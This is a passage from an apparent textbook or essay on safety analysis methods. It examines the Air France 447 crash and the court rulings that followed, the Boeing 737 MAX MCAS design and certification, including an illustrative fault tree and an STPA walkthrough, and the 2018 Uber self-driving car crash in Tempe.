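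These flights are also evidence against explaining the accident as a short chain of events. There was no sign that any of the 13 crews had carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four had not recognised the situation. They stayed safe because they held the aircraft roughly steady or descended. In 2003 a crew from the airline TAM came closer to what happened on flight 447. Both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them with the stick fully back, and set off several stall warnings, but they pushed the nose firmly down again each time.

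The BEA's human factors group asked whether another crew in the same situation would have responded in the same way. The 13 flights suggest that most crews would not have climbed as this one did, but that most would have missed the procedure. An analyst who considers only the climb will conclude that the remedy is better pilots. The missed procedure matters more for prevention because Airbus and the regulators were relying on crews to follow it.

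### Everyone relied on trained crews

Airbus classified a sudden loss of speed readings as "major", the second-lowest of four severity levels, reasoning that crews were trained in the procedure for it. The three pilots had each done one simulator exercise on unreliable speeds in the 2008–09 training season. In Airbus's own version of the exercise, the fault occurred just after take-off, when the aircraft handles very differently than at cruising altitude. Air France had also split the Airbus procedure in two, and a crew who did not think they were in danger could skip the part that reminded them to switch off the automation.

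Air France pilots had even less training for stalls. They learned about them through low-altitude demonstrations when they first qualified on the A320, and neither the conversion to the A330 nor the regular refresher courses covered them again. Airbus wrote in its training manual that practice in recovering from unusual attitudes was superfluous because the aircraft had protections. But iced probes remove those protections, so the pilots had not practised for the situation in which they would have to recover by themselves.

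The incidents should have corrected this belief. Between February 2005 and March 2009, airlines reported 16 cases to Airbus in which ice or water had probably blocked at least two probes on an A330 or A340. Nine of them happened in 2008, and in six the stall warning sounded. Airbus concluded each time that the systems had worked as designed, so it kept the classification at "major". It was right that the systems had not failed, but to check whether the classification was still right, it also needed to ask whether the crews had done what the classification assumed.

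The classification also limited what the regulators learned, because Airbus did not have to report "major" incidents to them. EASA learned of no further cases on these long-range aircraft between November 2005 and September 2008. Then DGAC forwarded a letter from the head of the airline Air Caraïbes, who had decided after two incidents to replace the probes on all his A330s. In December Airbus reported 17 cases to EASA. Airbus could not explain the rise in 2008, but said that the fleet's airworthiness was unaffected. On 30 March 2009 EASA told DGAC that it would keep the classification and would not make the new probes compulsory.

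Airbus had recommended the new Thales pitot probes in September 2007, partly because, Airbus said, they coped better with severe icing. It dropped that claim in November 2008, but tests by Thales supported it three months later. No wind tunnel could reproduce all the conditions at cruising altitude, so nobody could be sure that the new probes would have stayed free of ice on this flight. Work to replace the old probes began on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*.

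The fourth step of CAST, which examines the structure as a whole, shows how these decisions supported one another. The "major" rating depended on crews being able to cope. Pilots got little practice because the aircraft had protections and because a panel of European authorities had decided in 2004 that these failures needed no special training. Because of the rating, most of the contrary evidence did not reach EASA. Each decision had a reason, but all of them relied on the same assumption about crews, and no one was checking it.

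The BEA stated its conclusion as a "succession of events". The first was the icing and the loss of the autopilot. The other five concerned the crew, who destabilised the aircraft with their inputs, did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the relevant procedure, corrected too late and too little, did not notice that the aircraft was approaching a stall, and did not recognise the stall itself. But the report also analyses training, the fault display, the flight directors, the stall warning, the handling of earlier incidents and the oversight of Air France. Its 41 recommendations amount to the fifth step of CAST. Like the report on the Washington Metro collision, it combines an event-based conclusion with a good deal of systemic evidence.

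### Two courts, one history

French criminal courts then had to decide whether Airbus and Air France were guilty of involuntary manslaughter. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but appeal judges sent it to trial in 2021 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). At the trial in late 2022, even the prosecutors asked the court to drop the charges.

The court acquitted both companies on 17 April 2023. The presiding judge, Sylvie Daunis, listed four negligent acts by Airbus and one by Air France, according to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023). However, the court did not find a "certain link of causality" between these acts and the crash, as The Connexion's *Airbus and Air France cleared over plane crash that killed 228 people* reported.

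Such a doubt could arise because the companies' omissions could have led to the deaths only through what the pilots did. To apply the "but for" test, a court must therefore judge how the same pilots would have acted with better training or a clearer display. If better training would have raised their chance of recovering from five in ten to nine in ten, a safety engineer would insist on it, but a criminal court that needs certainty about this particular flight could still acquit.

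The prosecutors appealed and asked for convictions at the second trial, in autumn 2025. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal found both companies guilty. In *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the court set out six faults, four by Airbus and two by Air France.

| Company | Fault | What the court thought would otherwise have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Did not provide a message on the fault display naming the cause | The crew could have reacted properly |
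| Airbus | Had not introduced a new stall recovery procedure | The crew could have recovered; experts thought this was still possible at 35,000 feet |
| Airbus | Underrated the severity of the fault | EASA could have ordered changes to the procedure and training, and the aircraft could have been grounded |
| Airbus | Did not pass on adequate information to airlines | Airlines could have improved their training sooner |
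| Air France | Gave pilots missing or unsuitable training | The crew could have dealt with the situation |
| Air France | Made poor use of its own crews' reports from 2008 and 2009 | Pilots would have had the information they needed |

The court found, in nearly the same words for every fault, that each had contributed in an "indirect but certain" way to creating the situation that made the deaths possible. Under this wording, a court has to be certain only that a fault helped create the situation. It's hard to be sure that a trained crew would have saved the aircraft, but much easier to be sure that poor training helped to put an unprepared crew in the cockpit. The 2023 court, as far as the reports of its ruling show, required certainty that a fault had caused the crash itself.

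Airbus had argued that the pilots' errors broke the causal chain. The court rejected this argument, saying that the file did not support it. Japan's Supreme Court had reasoned similarly about the captain who kept descending over Yaizu.

The finding about severity is harder to reconcile with the BEA's account of events. EASA had heard about 17 cases, reviewed them with Airbus and itself decided to keep the same classification. It relied heavily on Airbus's analysis, so Airbus may well have misled it about the danger. Even so, a higher rating would have prevented the crash only if EASA had acted on it in time.

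Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) and DW both report that the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The phrase makes sense as a verdict on the companies' defence, which blamed the pilots, but it goes too far as an account of the accident and is hard to reconcile with a list of indirect contributions. A CAST analysis would include EASA and DGAC, which were not on trial, and would treat the pilots' inputs as part of the explanation but not all of it.

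The court fined each company €225,000, the maximum, which is a few minutes' revenue for either of them. For many of those involved, the ruling mattered more than the money. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) quoted Daniele Lamy, who lost her son in the crash and leads the victims' association, as saying that the ruling had "rehabilitated" the pilots. The pilots' union SNPL, a civil party in the case, had long objected to making the crew a moral crumple zone, though it did not use that term. SNPL's *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) says the ruling shows that the accident cannot be reduced to an isolated human error.

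The acquittal is not evidence for event-based models, nor is the conviction evidence for STAMP. Both courts found the companies negligent, so both looked well beyond the cockpit. They disagreed about whether the causal link between this negligence and the crash was certain enough for a conviction, and no accident model sets that standard. The appeal court still described a causal chain, but traced it further back. A ruling also cannot test how well a model finds hazards before they kill people, which is the model's main purpose.

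Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal matters. Airbus says in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that it wants a review of the legal questions, and points out that the ruling contradicts the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. Air France said its criminal liability had "previously been ruled out twice", according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Alain Jakubowicz, a lawyer for the families, told Reuters that there could be a third full trial if the Court of Cassation finds fault with the verdict.

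## The Boeing 737 MAX and software that did what it was specified to do

Boeing, like Airbus before the loss of flight 447, rated a dangerous fault as "major" because it expected trained crews to deal with it. The fault was unwanted activation of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the 737 MAX's flight control software. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on the two aircraft died.

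On both flights, a sensor supplied false angle-of-attack data, and MCAS responded as its requirements specified. The crashes therefore involved both a component failure and a design that was dangerous even when the software worked.

### How MCAS moved the tail

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous generation of 737s, and Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives two reasons for correcting this. Certification requires that the pitch controls not get lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

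MCAS made the correction by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Pilots use this surface to trim the aircraft, setting it so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS became active when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold. It then moved the stabiliser to lower the nose, and moved it back once the angle had dropped.

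The pilots could stop or reverse this movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. But if they did so and the measured angle was still high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again after five seconds. To stop MCAS from moving it again, the pilots had to disconnect the electric motor with a pair of cutout switches. They then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, during development, the company extended it to low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

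### Three flights with a false reading

On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on the Lion Air aircraft. The replacement was misaligned by about 21 degrees. Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, had miscalibrated it, and the FAA later revoked the shop's certificate, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). A test after installation should have revealed the error. The engineer said the result was satisfactory, but he had not recorded the values, and the photographs he gave investigators as proof showed a different aircraft.

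That evening another crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started just after take-off and continued until landing, about 96 minutes later. The captain worked out that his instruments were wrong and gave control to the first officer. Then an off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat pointed out that the aircraft was diving. After three automatic nose-down movements, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold, and the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. He turned it back on a few minutes later, but the movements returned, so he switched it off again and the crew trimmed by hand.

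The captain's report mentioned the disagreeing instruments and trim that was running the wrong way, but not the stick shaker or the cutout switches. By the time Lion Air's safety department acknowledged the report, at about 8:30 the next morning, the aircraft had taken off again with a new crew and crashed.

On that last flight, once the flaps were up, MCAS moved the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS acted again. The crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive, and then retracted them. MCAS then commanded more than 20 further nose-down movements in about six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few.

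In Ethiopia the left sensor suddenly showed 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees more than the right one. The captain partly countered the first MCAS movement and fully countered the second. The crew then used the cutout switches, as Boeing's procedure required, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder recorded two brief electric trim inputs, so the motor was apparently on again. Five seconds later MCAS lowered the nose.

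All these activations met the requirements. The autopilot was off, the flaps were up, and the measured angle of attack was high. The system was also designed to activate again after five seconds.

### How a "major" rating ended the analysis

Certification of a new aircraft function starts with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers ask what would happen if the function stopped working or acted when it should not, and assign each case a severity class. The class determines how rare the fault must be and how thoroughly they must analyse it.

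| Severity class | Effect | Usual limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Prevents continued safe flight and landing | One in a billion |
| Hazardous | Cuts safety margins so far, or loads the crew so heavily, that nobody can rely on them to perform accurately | One in 10 million |
| Major | Reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload significantly | One in 100,000 |
| Minor | Reduces safety margins or adds to the workload slightly | No strict limit |

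These are the usual limits for the four classes. KNKT also describes a 1988 FAA circular that has only three classes, and in its summary the limit for "major" is one in 10 million.

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major". Only the two highest severity classes required a fault tree or a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the possible failures of each part of a system and their effects. Boeing therefore made no fault tree for this hazard.

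The rating came largely from flight simulator tests that began in 2012. Boeing's engineers moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would and watched how pilots recovered. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and saw the nose drop. On a real flight, a false sensor reading that triggered MCAS would also have set off the stick shaker and warnings that the captain's and first officer's speed and altitude readings differed. Boeing left these alerts out of the tests because, it told investigators, it was testing the response to the stabiliser movement, whatever the cause.

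Boeing also used four assumptions about pilots, which it applied to all its models and which were consistent with FAA rules and guidance:

- Pilots readily recognise a movement they did not command and counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots immediately trim away any extra force on the column.
- Pilots follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

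FAA guidance also allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would respond within three seconds. In effect, Boeing treated the probability that they would fail to respond as zero. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but decided that several were no worse than one, because the pilots would trim the aircraft back each time. This assumption about pilots kept the rating at "major", so Boeing did not have to do the analyses that might have cast doubt on the assumption.

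When Boeing gave MCAS more power in 2016, it kept the rating. KNKT's report is inconsistent about how carefully Boeing checked this. According to one passage, Boeing tried a full low-speed activation in the simulator and rated it "minor", but according to another, no simulator test let the stabiliser reach 2.5 degrees. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found no documented safety analysis of MCAS software later than the version that worked only at high speed.

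The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alarms would affect pilots. It made seven recommendations to the FAA, including one to develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots. According to Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that when real crews faced several alarms at once, they did not behave as the certification had assumed.

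### A fault tree with invented numbers

A fault tree could have exposed the weakness of the single sensor, depending on what the analyst included. The top event would be a crash after an unwanted MCAS activation. Below it, an AND gate would join a false high reading and the crew's failure to stop the stabiliser in time. The false reading would have an OR gate below it, because a misaligned sensor, a broken vane or an electrical fault could each cause it.

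All the probabilities in this example are invented. For rare events, an OR gate adds. If misalignment occurs on one flight in 200,000, and a broken vane and an electrical fault on one in 400,000 each, the sensor gives a false high reading on about one flight in 100,000. An AND gate multiplies, so if pilots fail to respond one time in 100, the result is

1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

A crash is catastrophic, so the limit is one per billion flight hours. If a flight lasts about an hour, this design's rate of one crash in 10 million flights is 100 times the limit. If the pilots fail half the time, the risk is 50 times higher, at one crash in 200,000 flights.

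The right number for the pilots depends on what else is happening in the cockpit. The full rule for an AND gate is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given that A has happened)

An analyst who takes the pilots' failure rate from a simulator test without the alarms assumes that a false sensor reading does not affect how well pilots respond. On the 737 MAX it did, because the same sensor fault moved the stabiliser and set off the alarms. A fault tree can account for this if the analyst uses the failure rate of pilots dealing with all the alarms at once, but someone has to measure that rate. The NTSB cites a 2002 joint FAA and industry study that found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

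The three flights are too few to estimate how often crews fail, but they are hard to reconcile with the optimistic figure. If crews failed one time in 100, the chance of losing at least two of three aircraft would be about one in 3,400.

Suppose Boeing had required both sensors to show a high angle before MCAS could act. If each sensor gives a false reading on one flight in 100,000 and they fail independently, both are wrong on one flight in 10 billion. But if one sensor fault in 100 has a cause that affects both, such as a workshop misaligning them with the same faulty tool, both are wrong on about one flight in 10 million, a thousand times more often.

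| Design (invented numbers) | Pilots fail | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 time in 100 | 1 in 10 million flights |
| One sensor | 1 time in 2 | 1 in 200,000 flights |
| Two sensors that fail independently | 1 time in 2 | 1 in 20 billion flights |
| Two sensors, with 1 fault in 100 affecting both | 1 time in 2 | 1 in 20 million flights |

The second sensor still makes the aircraft a hundred times safer, but if the analyst overlooks the shared cause of failure, the fault tree shows a 100,000-fold improvement. On Flight 447, ice blocked all three airspeed probes at almost the same time.

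Boeing did analyse some combinations of sensor failures. JATR found that Boeing's internal study treated the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor along with false data from the other as the worst case. That combination was already catastrophic without MCAS, so Boeing did not revise the study when it added MCAS. But with the invented numbers, and if the sensors fail independently, a false reading from one sensor is about 100,000 times as common as a fault in both, and MCAS had made that single fault far more dangerous.

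### STPA in four steps

STPA starts by identifying the losses to prevent and needs no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out its four steps in a handbook for engineers. The example here applies those steps to MCAS in hindsight, using the investigators' findings.

**Losses and hazards.** The losses are deaths and the destruction of the aircraft. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. The two hazards for MCAS are that the angle of attack rises until the aircraft stalls, and that the aircraft flies too close to the ground when it is not landing. "MCAS fails" is not a hazard, because it names a part and a cause rather than a state of the whole system. The analyst turns each hazard into a safety constraint by reversing it, for example "the aircraft must stay clear of the ground". MCAS was meant to help prevent the first hazard, and at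 this step the analyst asks whether it could cause the second.

In the control structure, MCAS and the pilots both control the stabiliser. MCAS receives feedback from one angle-of-attack sensor, and its process model contains the speed, the measured angle, and whether the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. The model has no variable for a doubtful reading or for how many times the pilots have reversed MCAS's commands. The pilots get feedback from the trim wheel and the weight of the column, but nothing in the cockpit indicates that MCAS is acting. Boeing rejected an indicator light, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. Above the pilots are the airlines that train them, Boeing, which writes the manuals, and the FAA, which decides how much training a new model requires. A draft of the pilots' manual described MCAS, but the final version omitted the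 description, so both the pilots and the FAA's training specialists lacked information about it.

**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst goes through the four types for each controller and states the circumstances in which the action would be unsafe.

| Type | By MCAS | By the pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Does not lower the nose when the aircraft is close to a stall | Do not trim back or use the cutout switches |
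| Given when it creates a hazard | Lowers the nose when the true angle is normal and the ground is near | Retract the flaps while the sensor reading is false |
| Wrong time or order | Lowers the nose again five seconds after the pilots have corrected it | Cut off the motor before trimming the aircraft back |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | Keeps lowering the nose after the true angle has become safe | Stop trimming before they have fully countered MCAS |

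The analyst writes scenarios to explain how each unsafe action could happen. MCAS could lower the nose at a normal angle of attack because a misaligned, damaged or badly wired sensor has made its process model wrong. The pilots might not use the cutout switches because they have learned to expect a runaway stabiliser to move continuously, while MCAS moves it in bursts and stops when they trim. They might also be busy with the stick shaker and conflicting airspeed readings.

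In other scenarios, the pilots take the correct action but it doesn't work. They might cut off the trim motor and then find the trim wheel too hard to turn, because the force needed rises with speed and with how far the aircraft is out of trim. Boeing's engineering simulator could not have revealed this, since JATR found that the simulator's trim wheel did not reproduce these forces.

The scenarios lead to design requirements. MCAS would have to compare both sensors, stop if they disagreed, and limit its total movement as well as each burst. The pilots would need to know that MCAS existed, and Boeing would have to test them with all the alarms on.

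STPA also contradicts Boeing's reasoning about repeated activations. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep an unsafe control action on the list even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work in the worst case. Analysts following this rule could not have dropped repeated activations on the grounds that the pilots would counter them by trimming.

### What the older methods would also have found

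An FMEA would easily have found the dependence on a single sensor. The method is designed to find such weaknesses, and KNKT says it would have worked here. An analyst who listed everything that used the sensor's data should also have found the stick shaker, the disagreeing instruments and MCAS on that list. Boeing missed this combination because its hazard assessment started from the stabiliser's movement and did not consider what might cause it.

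Foreseeing the repeated activations also required no new method, since Boeing's own staff had thought of them. *Flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019), on the aviation blog Satcom Guru, argues in conventional terms that repetition gave a faulty MCAS unlimited authority, so Boeing should have rated the malfunction "hazardous". That rating would have triggered the fault tree and the FMEA.

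The single sensor and the repeated commands are also the first two safety issues in the conclusion of FAA (2022), the agency's review of the aircraft's return to service. The revised software compares the two sensors' readings and responds only once to each high reading. Competent conventional analysis could therefore have led to the most important software changes.

STPA has a clearer advantage in analyzing the pilots' actions. A fault tree would probably have had a single box for "crew fails to respond", which would not distinguish a crew that does nothing from one that cuts off the motor too early. The "wrong time or order" row in STPA prompts an analyst to consider the early cutout, which the Ethiopian crew's experience later showed to be dangerous. STPA also puts the manual and the FAA, which fault trees usually leave out, in the same diagram as the sensor.

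Some of these results depend on hindsight more than others. "MCAS lowers the nose when the true angle is normal" follows directly from the method, and any analyst in 2016 should have written it down. An analyst could also have asked whether pilots would be able to turn the heavy trim wheel, but would have needed flight data or a better simulator to find out. Retracting the flaps is an ordinary action after take-off, and it looks unsafe in the table mainly because the Lion Air crew did it with a false sensor reading. A full STPA of the flight controls would also have produced many other scenarios, and nobody can say how much attention the engineers would have given to the ones that later mattered.

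An STPA can go out of date like any other analysis. If Boeing had completed one in 2012 and not updated it when MCAS became more powerful, the analysis would have described a weaker system than the one that flew. Boeing might also not have followed the handbook, since JATR found that it had departed from its own instructions for safe design, which prioritized removing a hazard, or adding protection and warnings, over relying on pilots.

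### The regulator, the company and one pilot

*Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors for the crash. Their findings cover Boeing's assumptions, the repair shop, the installation in Denpasar, the incomplete report of the previous flight and the crew's handling of the emergency.

Much of the criticism from other bodies concerned the FAA. The agency lets selected Boeing employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, a common practice among aviation authorities. JATR did not object to this in principle, but it found that the FAA had at first kept the review of MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated it to Boeing. Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office supervising it had 45, including 24 engineers. There were also signs that Boeing's employees were under undue pressure while doing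 the FAA's work. JATR believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have made MCAS safer.

The FAA also received poor feedback from Boeing. Boeing's documents described MCAS in fragments, and the panel concluded that FAA engineers would not have learned from them which sensor signals it used or how far it could move the stabiliser. This reduces the blame on individual engineers but not on the agency, which could have refused to accept the documents. The House Transportation Committee was harsher, and wrote of conflicts of interest and a history of FAA bias in Boeing's favour.

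After the first crash, the FAA again relied on pilots. On 7 November 2018 it ordered that the flight manual include the symptoms of a false reading and instructions for crews to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The aircraft kept flying with the same software for four months, until the second crash.

In January 2021 federal prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, alleging that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements about how MCAS worked. The charge did not cover the decision to have MCAS rely on a single sensor. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and prosecutors deferred the case.

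Prosecutors then charged Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, with fraud. His lawyers called him a scapegoat and argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes to MCAS. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. The verdict means prosecutors did not prove that he committed fraud, but it does not settle whether the FAA had the information it needed.

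In October 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that the 346 people would not have died but for Boeing's conspiracy. The ruling gave the families the legal rights of crime victims. O'Connor reasoned that a properly informed FAA would have required more training, and that the pilots would then have been able to cope. This argument is a chain of "but for" steps, and the last one again depends on how trained pilots would have responded.

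In 2024 the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty. O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December. In 2025 the two sides made a new deal, which required Boeing to pay or invest about $1.1 billion and let it avoid prosecution. O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, writing that he did not think the deal served the public interest but that he had no authority to block it. Some families asked a federal appeals court to revive the case.

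## The Uber test car in Tempe, analysed by eight methods

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. Uber was testing the car, a Volvo XC90 to which it had added its own automated driving system. It employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit at the wheel, watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she spent most of the last six seconds before the crash looking down towards her phone. Catching the software's mistakes was most of the operator's job at Uber, whereas Boeing had counted on pilots to catch a fault in its software while they flew the aircraft.

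A group of researchers later analysed the crash with eight methods. They started from the same facts each time, so any differences in the results came from the methods.

### How the software misread a pedestrian

The car carried a laser scanner (lidar), eight radars and eleven cameras. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), these sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, and none failed. The software then had trouble classifying her and predicting where she would go.

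The software's prediction of an object's path depended heavily on how it classified the object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and that an unknown object would stay still. By default, it did not predict that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk, though it could detect that one was crossing if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. The software could use an object's earlier positions to correct these defaults, but whenever the classification changed, it stopped using them and treated the object as new.

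| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
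| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gently |

Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time, and her successive positions would have shown this however the software classified her. The train protection system at Fort Totten had a similar weakness because it kept no record of earlier states.

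Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed, and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The simulation tested only a case the engineers already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle others.

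### Why the car did not brake

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software registered an emergency. Uber defined this as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to, so they programmed it to delay braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. They called this delay action suppression. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

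Once that second had passed, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car would sound an alert and begin to slow gently. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that action suppression did less harm than the misclassification, although it looks like the worst fault in the design. If the car had started to brake 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up, it would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the speed would have been a little over 20 mph. Most of the chance to save her was lost in the four seconds before the 1.2-second mark, while the software was predicting that she would stay out of the car's path.

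The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic braking, sold as City Safety, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had not been designed to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. In STAMP's terms this was an overlap area, like the one between the air traffic controller and TCAS over Überlingen, and Uber dealt with it by switching off one of the controllers.

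Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. City Safety avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British group, also tested a standard XC90 on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict between the two systems by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing rules of priority with Volvo, and it left City Safety on.

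### A person as the monitor

Uber's operators had to watch the road with their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and record unusual events on a tablet. Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training, which included dummies simulating pedestrians. She had also covered this 11.2-mile loop 73 times with the software driving, a total of about 800 miles.

On the night of the crash, the operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap before the crash and on the same stretch of road. Her video service account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data did not support this. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02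 seconds before it.

The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. Allowing for an earlier sighting, the investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

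The NTSB cites research from air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants on automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system too little because it rarely goes wrong. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so more reliable software can make the human operator a less effective backup. An operator who has to correct the car every mile will keep watching, but one who has gone hundreds of miles without an emergency has learned that looking away usually does no harm.

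Uber's decisions made the job harder. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. Once the tablet had made recording simpler, Uber removed the second person so that it could run more cars. The remaining operator sometimes had to look away from the road to do her job, and had nobody beside her to notice if she looked away for other reasons.

Uber prohibited phone use and could dismiss people for it. A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, dismissing nine and retraining nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Like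 WMATA's bulletin about testing track circuits, the phone ban was a control action with very little feedback.

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, applied the idea of complacency to the managers too. In a separate statement, he wrote that Uber had decided it could do without the second person because everything was going so well.

### How the NTSB ranked the causes

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the automated system and "to monitor the driving environment", because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient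 oversight of testing.

This order does not match the emphasis of the rest of the report. Eleven of its 19 findings are about Uber, and two are mainly about what the operator did. All six recommendations are addressed to organisations. Uber had no safety division at the time, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in safety management.

Causation alone cannot justify the order either. Herzberg would probably have survived if Vasquez had been watching the road or if City Safety had been on. Either change alone would have been enough, so both factors have a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure.

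Green's online essay *Death By Uber 4* suggests that the NTSB follows an old convention in transport safety, in which the probable cause is the event nearest to the crash and anything earlier only contributes. This is a plausible guess, as the NTSB's report on the Uber crash does not define "probable cause". It also fits the Washington Metro report, which left the driver out of the probable cause, since she could not have stopped in time. If Green is right, "probable cause" means the last good opportunity to prevent a crash, which readers can easily mistake for the most important one.

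### Eight ways to draw one crash

Stanton, Salmon and colleagues specialise in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and organisations. When they wrote *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Britain had investigation branches for air, sea and rail accidents but none for roads. They wanted a method that a roads branch could use for both automated and ordinary cars, so they chose the Tempe crash.

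Three of the eight methods arrange events in branches or in order of time. The researchers' fault tree had the collision at the top and only AND gates below it, because it described one real crash and not the various ways a crash might happen. A bow-tie diagram puts a hazardous event in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and marks the barriers that should interrupt each path. In this case the hazardous event was the failure to detect the pedestrian. STEP (Sequential Timed Event Plotting) gives each person or machine a row on a timeline and draws arrows between their actions. It showed clearly who did what and when, but the method does not cover management or government.

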